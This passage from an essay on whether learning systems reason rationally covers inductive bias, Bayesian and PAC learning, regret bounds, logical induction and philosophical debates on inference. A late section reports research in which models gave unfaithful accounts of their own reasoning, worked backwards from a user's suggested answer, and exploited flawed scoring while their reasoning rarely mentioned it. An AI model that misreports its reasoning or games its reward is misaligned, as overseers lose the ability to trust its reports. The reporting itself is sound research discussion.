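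To go further, the robot needs an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose it prefers rules that use a single feature. There are six such rules, since each can copy or reverse one of the three features. Only "copy the first feature" fits the examples, so the robot predicts that the door is locked after six and open before. But if the programmer had supplied "light and trolley differ" as a ready-made feature, the rival rule would also have used a single feature.

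Dietterich noticed that the biases of existing programs were all of this kind. They concerned the written form of a rule, such as its length or the number of its alternatives, rather than its subject, such as soybeans or doors. He conjectured that no single set of logical axioms about the world could replace any of the biases he listed. He had no proof, and his colleague Benjamin Grosof found an exception. If a program considers only a finite number of rules, an observer can ascribe to it the belief that one of them is true. The robot fits this exception. With the added premise that the lock copies or reverses one of the three features, the four examples eliminate five of the six possibilities, and the robot can deduce the sixth.

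A preference is more flexible than a premise, though. Suppose the robot next finds the door locked at 001. No rule with a single feature fits any longer, and a robot that believed the premise would hold contradictory beliefs. A robot that merely prefers rules with fewer features moves on to rules with two. Only one of these, the rule that compares the light with the trolley, fits all five examples. The robot then reverses its predictions for all three cases it has not yet seen. No fixed set of beliefs about doors would produce this reversal, but anyone who knew the robot's bias could have predicted it.

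Dietterich's argument therefore shows that goals and knowledge do not determine what a learner will conclude, whether the learner is ID3 or a person who generalises, but it does not show that the conclusion is arbitrary. The argument is also mainly about learning algorithms. Between one example and the next, ID3 classifies objects by a fixed rule, and an observer can ascribe that rule to it and predict every answer. Similarly, an observer can ascribe to the trained delivery robot the knowledge that route B is quicker, even if nobody could have deduced from its early deliveries that training would produce this result.

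Paul Rosenbloom and Jans Aasman tried to build the inductive leap into the program, using Soar, an architecture for intelligent systems that Newell had helped to develop. *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* explains that a program can start with a theory that includes statements it does not yet believe. Suppose the program classes dolphins as fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program can explain this by combining "dolphins are mammals" with "mammals are warm-blooded", and then start to believe the explanation. In the extreme case, the theory could generate every possible statement, all of them unbelieved, and examples would determine which ones the program adopted. Examples alone cannot do this, as the sixteen rules show, and their theory included rules for making inductive leaps, which put the bias into readable form but did not remove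 it.

Dietterich saw the lack of a standard as the deeper problem. An observer could check whether LEX had become faster without making mistakes, but nobody could say what an ideal learner would conclude from 290 soybean plants. Researchers have since proposed several theories of what such a learner would conclude.

### Learning as a rational choice

Doyle (1988), in *On Rationality and Learning*, used decision theory to define learning as the interpretation of experience through rational changes of mental state. A change is rational if it has the highest expected utility, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. By this definition, someone who memorises the shape of the 20,000th leaf they see is wasting memory, and someone who buys a camera may rationally refuse to learn how cameras work. Like the choices Doyle later called implicitly rational, a rational change need not result from calculation.

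Doyle's reply removes the requirement that a conclusion must follow logically from the evidence. Before the robot has any bias, eight of the sixteen rules classify the door as "locked" and eight as "open". If the robot gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the door is on route B, that route takes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes on average. Route A takes 30, so the robot does best to treat the door as locked. It can choose this way on the basis of utility, even though the evidence doesn't settle whether the door is locked. But the probability of 0.5 comes from treating all sixteen rules as equally likely, which is another bias.

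Doyle himself doubted that decision theory could yield a general method of learning. Scientists look for theories that are simple, general and powerful, but these aims conflict. He cited Arrow's theorem, which shows that no procedure for combining conflicting rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He concluded that every specific method of learning is irrational in some way or has built-in biases. He thought one could still criticise a bias by asking whether it serves the learner's purposes.

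It is unclear whose purposes those are when the learner is a neural network. Doyle counted hill-climbing, which improves a score by repeated small steps, among the methods that calculate how to change a mental state, and training a network is a method of this type. But the developers chose the measure of error, and a small step that reduces it may not be the best change available. Doyle allowed that designers can rationally use a learning method that ignores the agent's own preferences. By his standard, the developers may be rational to train the network as they do, but whether the network learns rationally remains open.

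### Putting the bias into a prior

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, offer the best-known standard. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rule before it has seen any data. When an observation contradicts a rule, the learner sets that rule's probability to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. (If observations can be mistaken, it lowers the probability instead of removing the rule.)

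Suppose the robot starts by giving every rule a probability of 1/256. After the four examples, the sixteen rules that fit them have a probability of 1/16 each, and the robot gives "locked" a probability of 0.5 in every unseen case. Now suppose its prior favours simple rules. It divides half of the probability equally among the six rules that depend on only one feature, so each gets 1/12. It divides the other half equally among the remaining 250, so each gets 0.002. After the same examples, "copy the first feature" has a probability of about 0.74. In case 100, where that rule predicts a locked door, the robot gives "locked" a probability of 0.86.

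The robot can revise its beliefs without contradiction. If it then finds the door locked at 001, it rules out the rule it had rated most probable, eight equally probable rules remain, and its probability for each of the other three cases returns to 0.5. An observer who knows the prior and the data can predict these changes. The Bayesian theory therefore supplies much of what Dietterich found missing, provided the observer may count the prior as part of what the learner knows.

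Dietterich had considered this repair and doubted it, because nobody can assign probabilities without first choosing a vocabulary for listing the possibilities. Many Bayesians would accept that and reply that a rational agent can start with any probabilities, provided it revises them correctly. Two rational agents with the same evidence may then disagree about every unseen case. The learner also has to give the true rule, or one close to it, some probability at the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

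Another assumption is logical omniscience, which means knowing all the logical consequences of what one knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't done the calculation.

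Ordinary training is not Bayesian updating, because it ends with one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian would keep every set that fits the data and give each a probability. Training does have biases, which come from the network's layout, its starting weights and the size of the steps. But nobody has to write these down as a prior, and favouring some weights over others does not make training an exact Bayesian calculation. Whether a finished language model revises its stated probabilities as Bayes's theorem requires is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

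### Guarantees without a prior

Dietterich also suggested asking in which environments a learning method works, rather than seeking one that is rational everywhere. Leslie Valiant had proposed a criterion of this sort, "probably approximately correct" learning, in 1984. Suppose that the true rule is one of N, and that the learner adopts any rule that fits m examples drawn at random. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore below N × e^(−εm). This chance is below δ if m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

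For the door's 256 rules, the formula shows that 86 examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 10 per cent. If the robot considers only the six rules with one feature, and one of them is true, 48 are enough. This does not contradict the even split of the sixteen rules, because after 86 random visits the robot will very probably have met every case that comes up often, and the cases it has missed will cause few errors. The guarantee depends on the future resembling the past, so it no longer holds if the caretaker changes his habits.

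The same count gives a weak result for neural networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula gives a bound of about 220 million training examples. Networks of that size learn to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples. The formula is correct, but it doesn't explain their success, which must depend on some bias in training that narrows down the settings.

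Regret theory goes further and makes no assumption about where the data come from. Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed rule in a comparison set. A learner can keep regret low by exponential weighting. The learner starts by giving each rule a weight of 1. In each round it follows a rule picked at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then multiplies every rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that rule's loss in the round, between 0 and 1, and η is a small positive constant.

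A bound follows from watching the sum of the weights. The sum starts at N. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best rule, whose total loss is L*. In a round where the learner's expected loss is p, the sum falls to at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times its previous value. If L is the learner's total expected loss, this gives e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), and taking logarithms gives

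L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With 10 rules and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a rule with the maximum loss in a round loses about 13 per cent of its weight. The bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round. A million rules would raise it only to about 83, and the bound per round falls as the number of rounds grows.

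The bound holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the learner fail, but a learner that meets it can still know nothing about new cases. If the robot uses all 256 door rules and meets the four unseen cases once each, the bound is 3.3 mistakes out of a possible 4. The learner improves through repetition and feedback. Its bias now lies in the choice of rules it is compared with, and if all of them are bad, a learner with no regret may be bad too. Exponential weighting also requires the loss each rule would have had, but a robot that takes route A does not find out whether the door on route B was open.

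Researchers have proved similar regret bounds for learning by small gradient steps when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the parameters. Neural networks' losses are not convex, so these proofs do not apply to them. A network that has stopped learning can have high regret. For example, a trained robot that keeps taking route B after route A becomes faster adds to its regret, on average, with every trip.

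### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction does not assume logical omniscience. It builds on an older argument for the laws of probability, the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose that someone gives "the door is open" and "the door is locked" a probability of 0.6 each. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the door is open, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is locked. They pay $1.20 and get back at most a dollar, because the door can't be both open and locked.

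A reasoner without unlimited computing power cannot avoid every Dutch book, because it may fail to notice that two mathematical statements exclude each other. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a daily market, where a share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process slowly proves theorems, and the reasoner has to set prices before the proofs arrive. It meets the criterion if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A polynomial-time trader is one whose strategy a computer can calculate in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

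A reasoner might keep pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could then sell one share in each. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader collects 30 cents a share, pays out 10 cents on average, and gets richer without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. So a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics and still have reasonable probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the exact definition and a theorem that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

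The theorem concerns long-run behaviour. In 1986, Dietterich objected to an earlier criterion that only required a learner to reach the right theory eventually. He wrote that for practical systems "limiting behavior is virtually irrelevant", since what matters is how good the learner's beliefs are now. His objection also applies to the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, converges slowly as far as anyone can prove, and does not choose what to reason about. They call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

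No finite record of answers could show that a neural network meets the criterion, because the criterion concerns an endless sequence of prices. It is easier to show that some networks fail. If a network with fixed weights keeps giving a statement a probability of 0.9 after the deductive process has proved it, a trader can buy a share for 90 cents every day and gain 10 cents each time, without risk or limit. To meet the criterion, a system must keep revising its probabilities as proofs arrive.

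### Hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for agents that make a series of decisions rather than only setting prices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The agent has to satisfy two conditions with respect to some set of hypotheses.

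- No overestimation: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by choosing what it recommends, and the hypothesis has to fall short. Its record, the sum of reward minus promise over all the tests, must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

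At the fork, let the reward be 1 minus the length of the trip in hours. Route A always yields 0.5, and route B yields 0.53 on average if the door is open 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent always takes A and estimates its reward at 0.5. If a hypothesis recommends B and predicts 0.52, its prediction is higher than the agent's estimate on every trip, so the agent has to keep trying B. On these trips the average reward is higher than predicted, and the hypothesis's record improves. The agent can then no longer reject the hypothesis, so it has to raise its own estimate to at least 0.52. Because it may not overestimate, it must receive that much on average, which requires taking B on most trips. Further hypotheses can predict rewards even closer to 0.53, so the agent has to take B nearly always.

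Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bets on remote binary digits of π. One option pays the value of the digit, 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount. Bayesian decision theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit. An agent that meets the new criterion but cannot predict the digits better than chance learns to take the bet when the known amount is below one half and to refuse it when the amount is above one half.

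They also consider an offer that depends on the agent's own choice. One option always pays one half. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option runs into a contradiction, because whichever option it knows it will pick, the other is better. Regret theory does not help either. Under its way of counting, an agent that always takes the sure half could have had 1 each time, and every deterministic agent has an average regret of at least a quarter per round. The new criterion depends only on rewards the agent receives, so an agent can meet it by always taking the half and estimating that it will receive a half.

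The choice of hypotheses still introduces a bias. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the set of hypotheses to the rules that a Bayesian prior gives nonzero probability. The set might contain everything a computer can calculate within a certain time, or all three-layer neural networks. Their theory covers only agents that pursue the reward of the present decision and ignore its effects on later ones. Like logical induction, the theory concerns the long run, so it doesn't determine how an agent should bet when it first meets a digit of π. They argue that no theory could give the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for every problem.

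They also prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion, but this does not mean that training a neural network produces such an agent. The delivery robot with fixed weights fails the criterion once the door on B is open only 70 per cent of the time and B yields 0.47 on average. If the robot still estimates 0.53, it overestimates. If its estimate falls to 0.47, a hypothesis that recommends A with a promised value of 0.5 exceeds that estimate on every trip, but the robot never takes A to test it. A robot that kept learning and occasionally tried A might meet the criterion.

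## Whether inference must be explicit to be rational

A robot could meet every one of these criteria and still not satisfy a philosopher who understands rationality as reasoning. The criteria concern its estimates and choices and leave out how it arrives at them. Her case against learned systems fits into a short argument:

1. To infer a conclusion rationally, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason.
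2. Taking premises to support a conclusion requires representing that support in some form.
3. A learned system only associates inputs with outputs, so it represents no such support.
4. Therefore a learned system does not infer.

To conclude that learned systems are not rational, she must also hold that nobody can rationally reach a belief or a choice without inferring it. The first two premises come from a debate about human thought, but the third is a claim about machines, and experiments are relevant to it.

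### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and she concludes that they are wet. For this to be an inference, the first two thoughts must do more than cause the third. A habitual depressive may find that thinking "I am having so much fun" always makes him think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he hasn't inferred it, because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering. Boghossian's "taking condition", that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, is the first premise of the argument above.

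The condition explains some otherwise puzzling facts. A mathematician is disturbed to hear that her inference is not deductively valid, but a scientist may not be, because he only took his premises to make his conclusion likely. And nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic because, although it follows from them, an ordinary person cannot see that it does without the long proof.

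Boghossian restricts the condition to reasoning that is conscious and voluntary. He allows that much human thinking is automatic and may work by causal mechanisms alone. But he argues that if a conclusion simply came to a fully rational person, they would have to check it by reasoning with no blind spots.

Boghossian's later essay *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) denies that machines infer. He wants a notion of inference that makes sense of holding thinkers responsible for reasoning well or badly, and when a machine errs, people blame its designers, builders or users. This reason applies whether or not a system learns, so it excludes planners and trained networks alike, and even the theorem prover that seemed to be a model of good reasoning. His standard also excludes animals, which in his view lack the necessary control over their thinking. A critic who wants to show that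 learned systems fall short of explicit reasoners therefore needs a weaker standard than Boghossian's, one that a theorem prover meets and a network fails.

### The Tortoise and the theorem prover

Such a standard is hard to find, for a reason Lewis Carroll set out in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that too, but each statement he grants leads to another of the same kind, and months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps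 without reaching the end.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion means accepting one more premise, then no inference can finish. A theorem prover would get stuck in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's planner stores a list of statements that includes "the door is locked" and "if the door is locked, route A is quicker". To conclude that route A is quicker, the planner needs a procedure that adds the second half of a conditional whenever the list contains the conditional and its first half. If the programmer stored this rule as another statement in the list, the planner would need a second procedure to apply it. Real programs avoid the regress because the rule is part of the code that works on the statements, and that code draws the conclusion without using any representation of the step as justified.

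Boghossian knew that the regress threatened his condition, and he tried several ways to avoid it. One was to say that a thinker takes premises to support a conclusion by following a rule. But someone who follows the rule "answer every email at once" has to grasp the rule, notice that an email has arrived and infer that he must answer it, so the regress continues. Another was to treat rule-following as just a disposition to pass from certain thoughts to others, which would stop the regress but would also make the depressive a reasoner. In 2012 Boghossian concluded that nobody can analyse rule-following into anything simpler. By 2018 he was more hopeful. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left, and a forehand if it comes to her right, acts on that general intention without inferring anything from it. A thinker's grasp that some premises support a conclusion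 might guide her in the same way, and in the simplest cases that grasp comes from intuition and needs no earlier inference.

The example of the tennis player supports Boghossian's view of human beings but weakens the case against networks. If a state with general content can guide behaviour without an inference, the critic cannot say that a system must derive its steps from stated rules. The critic has to show that networks lack such states.

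Other philosophers would drop the condition. Wright (2012) recommended this in his reply to Boghossian, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have inferred. McHugh and Way's *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) makes the most detailed case. If taking is a belief about support, a child who works out where a friend is hiding must have the concept of a reason, or of one thing following from another. The belief would also have to be rational. A detective's belief that fingerprints on the weapon support the butler's guilt seems to be inferred from a more general principle, and then the regress starts again.

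McHugh and Way also examine seemingly good evidence for the condition. It would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that one will pass a test while judging that horoscopes support no such conclusion. They reply that this shows at most that a reasoner must not judge the support to be missing, not that she must judge it to be present. They also distinguish representing a premise as support from merely treating it as support, which means using it in a way that would be appropriate only if it supported the conclusion. They find it plausible that inference involves treating. If treating is enough, the second premise of the argument fails, and a network could infer without representing any relation of support. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, keeps the word "taking" but defends an unreflective version of it, drawing partly on research with animals.

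### Buckner's elephants and lions

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has tried to say what inference without language requires. His article "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds", as reported in Kever (2017), *Do animals think rationally?*, draws on field studies and laboratory experiments. Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park distinguish people by ethnicity, sex and age. They treat adult Maasai men, who sometimes kill elephants, as a threat, but not Kamba men or the women and children of either group. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull, but lions in one reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck or trip in a sandy river bed, and they hunt them there.

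On Buckner's account, an animal of this kind draws a practical inference by classifying its situation. The lion sees the giraffe in the sand as relevantly similar to prey it can bring down, which makes attacking it a suitable way to get food. Buckner requires the judgement of similarity to depend on the particular features under which the animal represents the situation, so that those features explain what it does. The features must also fit the environment. Sand does make a giraffe easier to kill, but a lion that attacked giraffes standing near a certain kind of bush would be making a poor inference.

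Buckner also looks for some control over these judgements, since an animal that could only follow them would hardly be reasoning. He finds it in signals of confidence. In a typical experiment, a monkey sorts patterns and can skip a trial for a small but certain reward. Monkeys tend to skip the difficult trials. Buckner concludes that some animals have an internal signal of how sure they are and use it to choose between options. They can do this without forming a sentence about evidence, and the signal plays part of the role that Boghossian assigns to taking.

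These conditions exclude Boghossian's depressive, since his fun does not resemble anything that indicates suffering. Buckner and Boghossian both hold that a content-sensitive transition is not enough. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith held that it was, and Boghossian used the depressive to reject that view. Kornblith's example was the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for a visitor that has proved harmless.

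The trained delivery robot meets only some of Buckner's conditions. It picks route B because its inputs resemble those on which B brought reward, and that resemblance is a reliable guide as long as the door is open often enough. But the description of the robot includes no signal of confidence that it can act on. If its network also estimated how wrong its scores were likely to be, and the robot stopped to ask the caretaker when that estimate was high, it would come closer to meeting the conditions, still without needing a readable premise about the door.

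### An empiricist account of neural networks

Buckner extended his argument to machines in his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. Critics of neural networks often associate them with the view that the mind starts as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus expressed this view with a formula in which cognition depends on algorithms, formats of representation, innate knowledge and experience. On his reading, an empiricist sets innate knowledge and formats to zero, keeps the algorithms to a minimum and leaves the rest to experience. In the book's opening chapter, *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, Buckner (2023) replies that hardly any empiricist has believed this. A mind with no structure would learn nothing. The behaviourists relied on inborn needs, reflexes and biases of attention, and Locke and Hume assumed even more innate structure.

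His moderate empiricism allows a mind to begin with general faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, but not with innate concepts or theories of particular subjects. He argues that successful networks have a similar design, and proposes a fair comparison between systems programmed with abstract knowledge and systems with general capacities to acquire it.

His best-developed example is abstraction. Locke held that people form a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles, but he never explained how, and opponents accused empiricists of appealing to magic. Convolutional networks, which are used to recognise images, provide a mechanism. One layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, for instance to find edges at a certain angle. The next layer keeps only the strongest response in each small area, which discards the edge's exact position. Further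 layers find combinations of edges and again discard details of position. After many such layers, the network can respond the same way to triangles of different sizes and positions, although nobody gave it a definition of a triangle.

This explains how a network could acquire something like a general concept. It doesn't yet explain how the network draws conclusions with that concept, a gap that Buckner's critics emphasize. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary first given at a round table on the book, grants that his defence of empiricism is sophisticated but adds that even systems such as ChatGPT-4o struggle with problems that troubled earlier networks. That judgement concerned the models of early 2025. The commentary also describes the whole debate as a repeat of the quarrels of the 1990s.

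Some philosophers would not draw a sharp boundary between associating and inferring. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) places transitions on a continuum from merely causal ones to conscious inferences in language. *Rethinking Inference* rejects the assumptions that inference requires language and that it requires following explicit rules, and classifies cases along three dimensions. On such views, the word "only" in the critic's third premise wrongly assumes that a sharp boundary exists.

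### Jumping twice

The debates of the 1990s began with a 1988 article by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". They observed that thinking is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can infer it from "P and Q and R". A system that builds thoughts from reusable symbols has this property because it uses the same parts and rules in each case, but a network can learn one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either lacks structured symbols, which leaves the systematicity of thought unexplained, or has them and is merely a classical symbol system built from different material.

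In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could use a newly learned word in combinations they had learned with other words. They used about 20,000 simple commands, such as "walk twice and turn left", each paired with the right sequence of actions. Networks trained on a random four-fifths of the commands carried out nearly all the others correctly. Lake and Baroni then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. The networks learned to carry out "jump" and "walk twice", but got "jump twice" and similar commands right only about 1 per cent of the time.

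In 2023 the same two researchers published a network that did far better. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages in which the words kept changing meaning, so it had to work out new words from a few examples and combine them. On new problems of this kind it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80 per cent right. It made mistakes on fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands, but it failed completely when a command required a longer sequence of actions than any in its training.

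Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this network is systematic because Lake and Baroni trained it to be, whereas a symbol system has to be. That is a fair point about explaining human thought, but it gives less support to the critic's third premise, that learned systems only associate inputs with outputs. A network that correctly applies "twice" to a verb it has never seen combined with anything has learned an operation, however imperfect, that it can apply to new material.

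### From Dallas to Austin

Behaviour alone cannot show which operation a network performs. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* (Gubelmann 2026) illustrates this with BERT, an early language model, and a hypothetical set of 400,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence contradicts the other exactly when only the first contains a negation. A model trained to look for the word "not" would match a person who understood contradiction on every pair, but it would be using a shortcut. Gubelmann requires that the relation between premise and conclusion be the decisive cause of the answer, and he argues that neural language models probably fail this test in principle.

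Researchers can look for such causes. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was easier to interpret, because they could label many of its patterns of activity by the texts that triggered them. Then they traced which patterns strengthened which others and checked the results by altering activity in the original model.

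One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The tracing showed that "Dallas" activated a pattern for Texas, which combined with a pattern for capitals to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct route. The model was therefore not just recalling a memorised phrase. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used the one for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta".

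This kind of internal evidence might have persuaded the sceptic at the fork. The Texas pattern functions as an intermediate conclusion, since replacing it changes the answer to the one that would follow from the replacement. We would not expect that if the model only associated whole questions with whole answers. So if "only associates" means that nothing between input and output functions as a premise, the third premise is false of this model on this question. But the result does not show that the model represents Texas as a reason for answering "Austin". Someone who fully accepts the taking condition can therefore still deny that the model inferred anything, though she would have to say the same about a theorem prover.

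One also cannot generalise from the Dallas example to everything a language model does. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found a case that supports Gubelmann. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

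Gubelmann contrasts language models with adult humans, who he says will more often than not give their actual reasons. This may be too generous to humans. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. They said they chose it for its quality, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that its position had affected their choice.

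### Whether written steps cause the answer

Reasoning models write readable steps before they answer. These steps do not make them explicit reasoners, since the models still produce every word from fitted weights. But each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a written step can influence the answer, though not in every case.

Lindsey and colleagues compared how a model handled three problems. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root internally and wrote it down. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out, it wrote down a figure without performing any calculation they could detect. In the third case, the user added that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to the cosine that would produce it, then presented that cosine as a step towards the answer. The written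 working looked plausible every time, but it described how the model reached its answer only in the first case.

In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned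 it in fewer than 2 per cent.

However, a hint that simply names an answer needs no working, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection later in 2025. They distinguished written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that the model needs to compute it. When they made the hints so complicated that the model had to work through several steps to use them, it generally wrote those steps out. The two results are compatible, because written steps can help produce an answer without listing everything that caused it.

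Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University doubt that useful intermediate steps are useful because of their meaning. They trained small networks to find paths through mazes, using examples that each contained the record of a standard search procedure followed by the path it found. The records helped, but networks trained on correct records often produced an invalid record and then a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze with a record from a different maze. Networks trained on these irrelevant records did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar types of maze. The group's paper "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" (2025) urges other researchers not to describe such text as thinking.

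Their experiment shows that extra text can improve answers without serving as an argument for them. But it used small networks trained from scratch on one type of puzzle, so it does not show that a large model's algebra is equally irrelevant to its result. In Lindsey's first problem, the algebra was plainly relevant to the result.

Gubelmann's remedy is to have a network translate questions into logic for a theorem prover, so that the prover derives its verdict from the premises. A translation error can still give the prover the wrong premises, and the method works only for questions that people can express in formal logic.

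### Starting from the weights or from the conversation

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where the analysis should start. Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022) starts with what a model is built to do. He wrote that someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, therefore" is in effect asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, not instructing the model to make a deduction. "Socrates is mortal" is a good answer to that question. He therefore advised caution with words such as "knows" and "believes", especially for a bare model that has no contact with the world apart from text.

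In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, which they argue we can make without a theory of mind. They reason that answering a question is evidence of knowledge, that knowledge involves belief, and that acting involves intention, so a sophisticated language model probably has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They reject the reply that it is "just" a predictor of words, since we cannot tell from a low-level description of a system which high-level descriptions are also true of it. Its blunders in reasoning don't rule out these mental states either, because people blunder too.

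Cappelen and Dever are right to object to the word "just" in "just predicting the next word". The model that answered "Austin" predicted that word using an intermediate step, Texas. Shanahan's description of the task is accurate but leaves open how the model performs it. Cappelen and Dever's argument from a model's answers to its having knowledge is weaker. Block's machine would also answer questions for an hour, but most people would stop saying it has knowledge once they learned how it works. If behaviour is only evidence, as they say, then facts about the mechanism can count against it. The invented cosine and the schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 are evidence against taking a model's stated reasons at face value. These examples are much weaker evidence against the claim that it infers, since the model did get 95 by combining intermediate results.

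Gubelmann has another objection, which no discovery about intermediate results could answer. He takes practical reasoning to be about how to live a good life and to require a reasoner for whom things can go well or badly. A language model downloaded onto a processor has no such life, so he denies that it can reason about what to do. By this standard, the delivery robot's planner doesn't do practical reasoning either, even though it compares the two routes and picks the quicker one.

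## Which learned systems are agents

Only an agent can choose rationally or irrationally. Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) uses glaciers as an example of things that affect their surroundings without being agents, because there is nothing a glacier is supposed to achieve. Gubelmann sets a high standard for agency, requiring a reasoner with a life that can go well or badly. Others have proposed lower standards, which sort learned systems in different ways. Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does, interpretationists at how well an observer can predict it, and a group of researchers mostly from DeepMind at what it would do if its actions had different effects.

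### Learning what an action makes possible

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Dretske's criterion requires a system to have an internal state correlated with some feature of its surroundings, to learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and to learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when the bird sees a red pellet. If pecking in that state brings tasty food, the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs, and it would not have learned this if the state had nothing to do with pellets. A thermostat also has a state correlated with the temperature, but it fails the criterion because its makers built in the connection to the heating.

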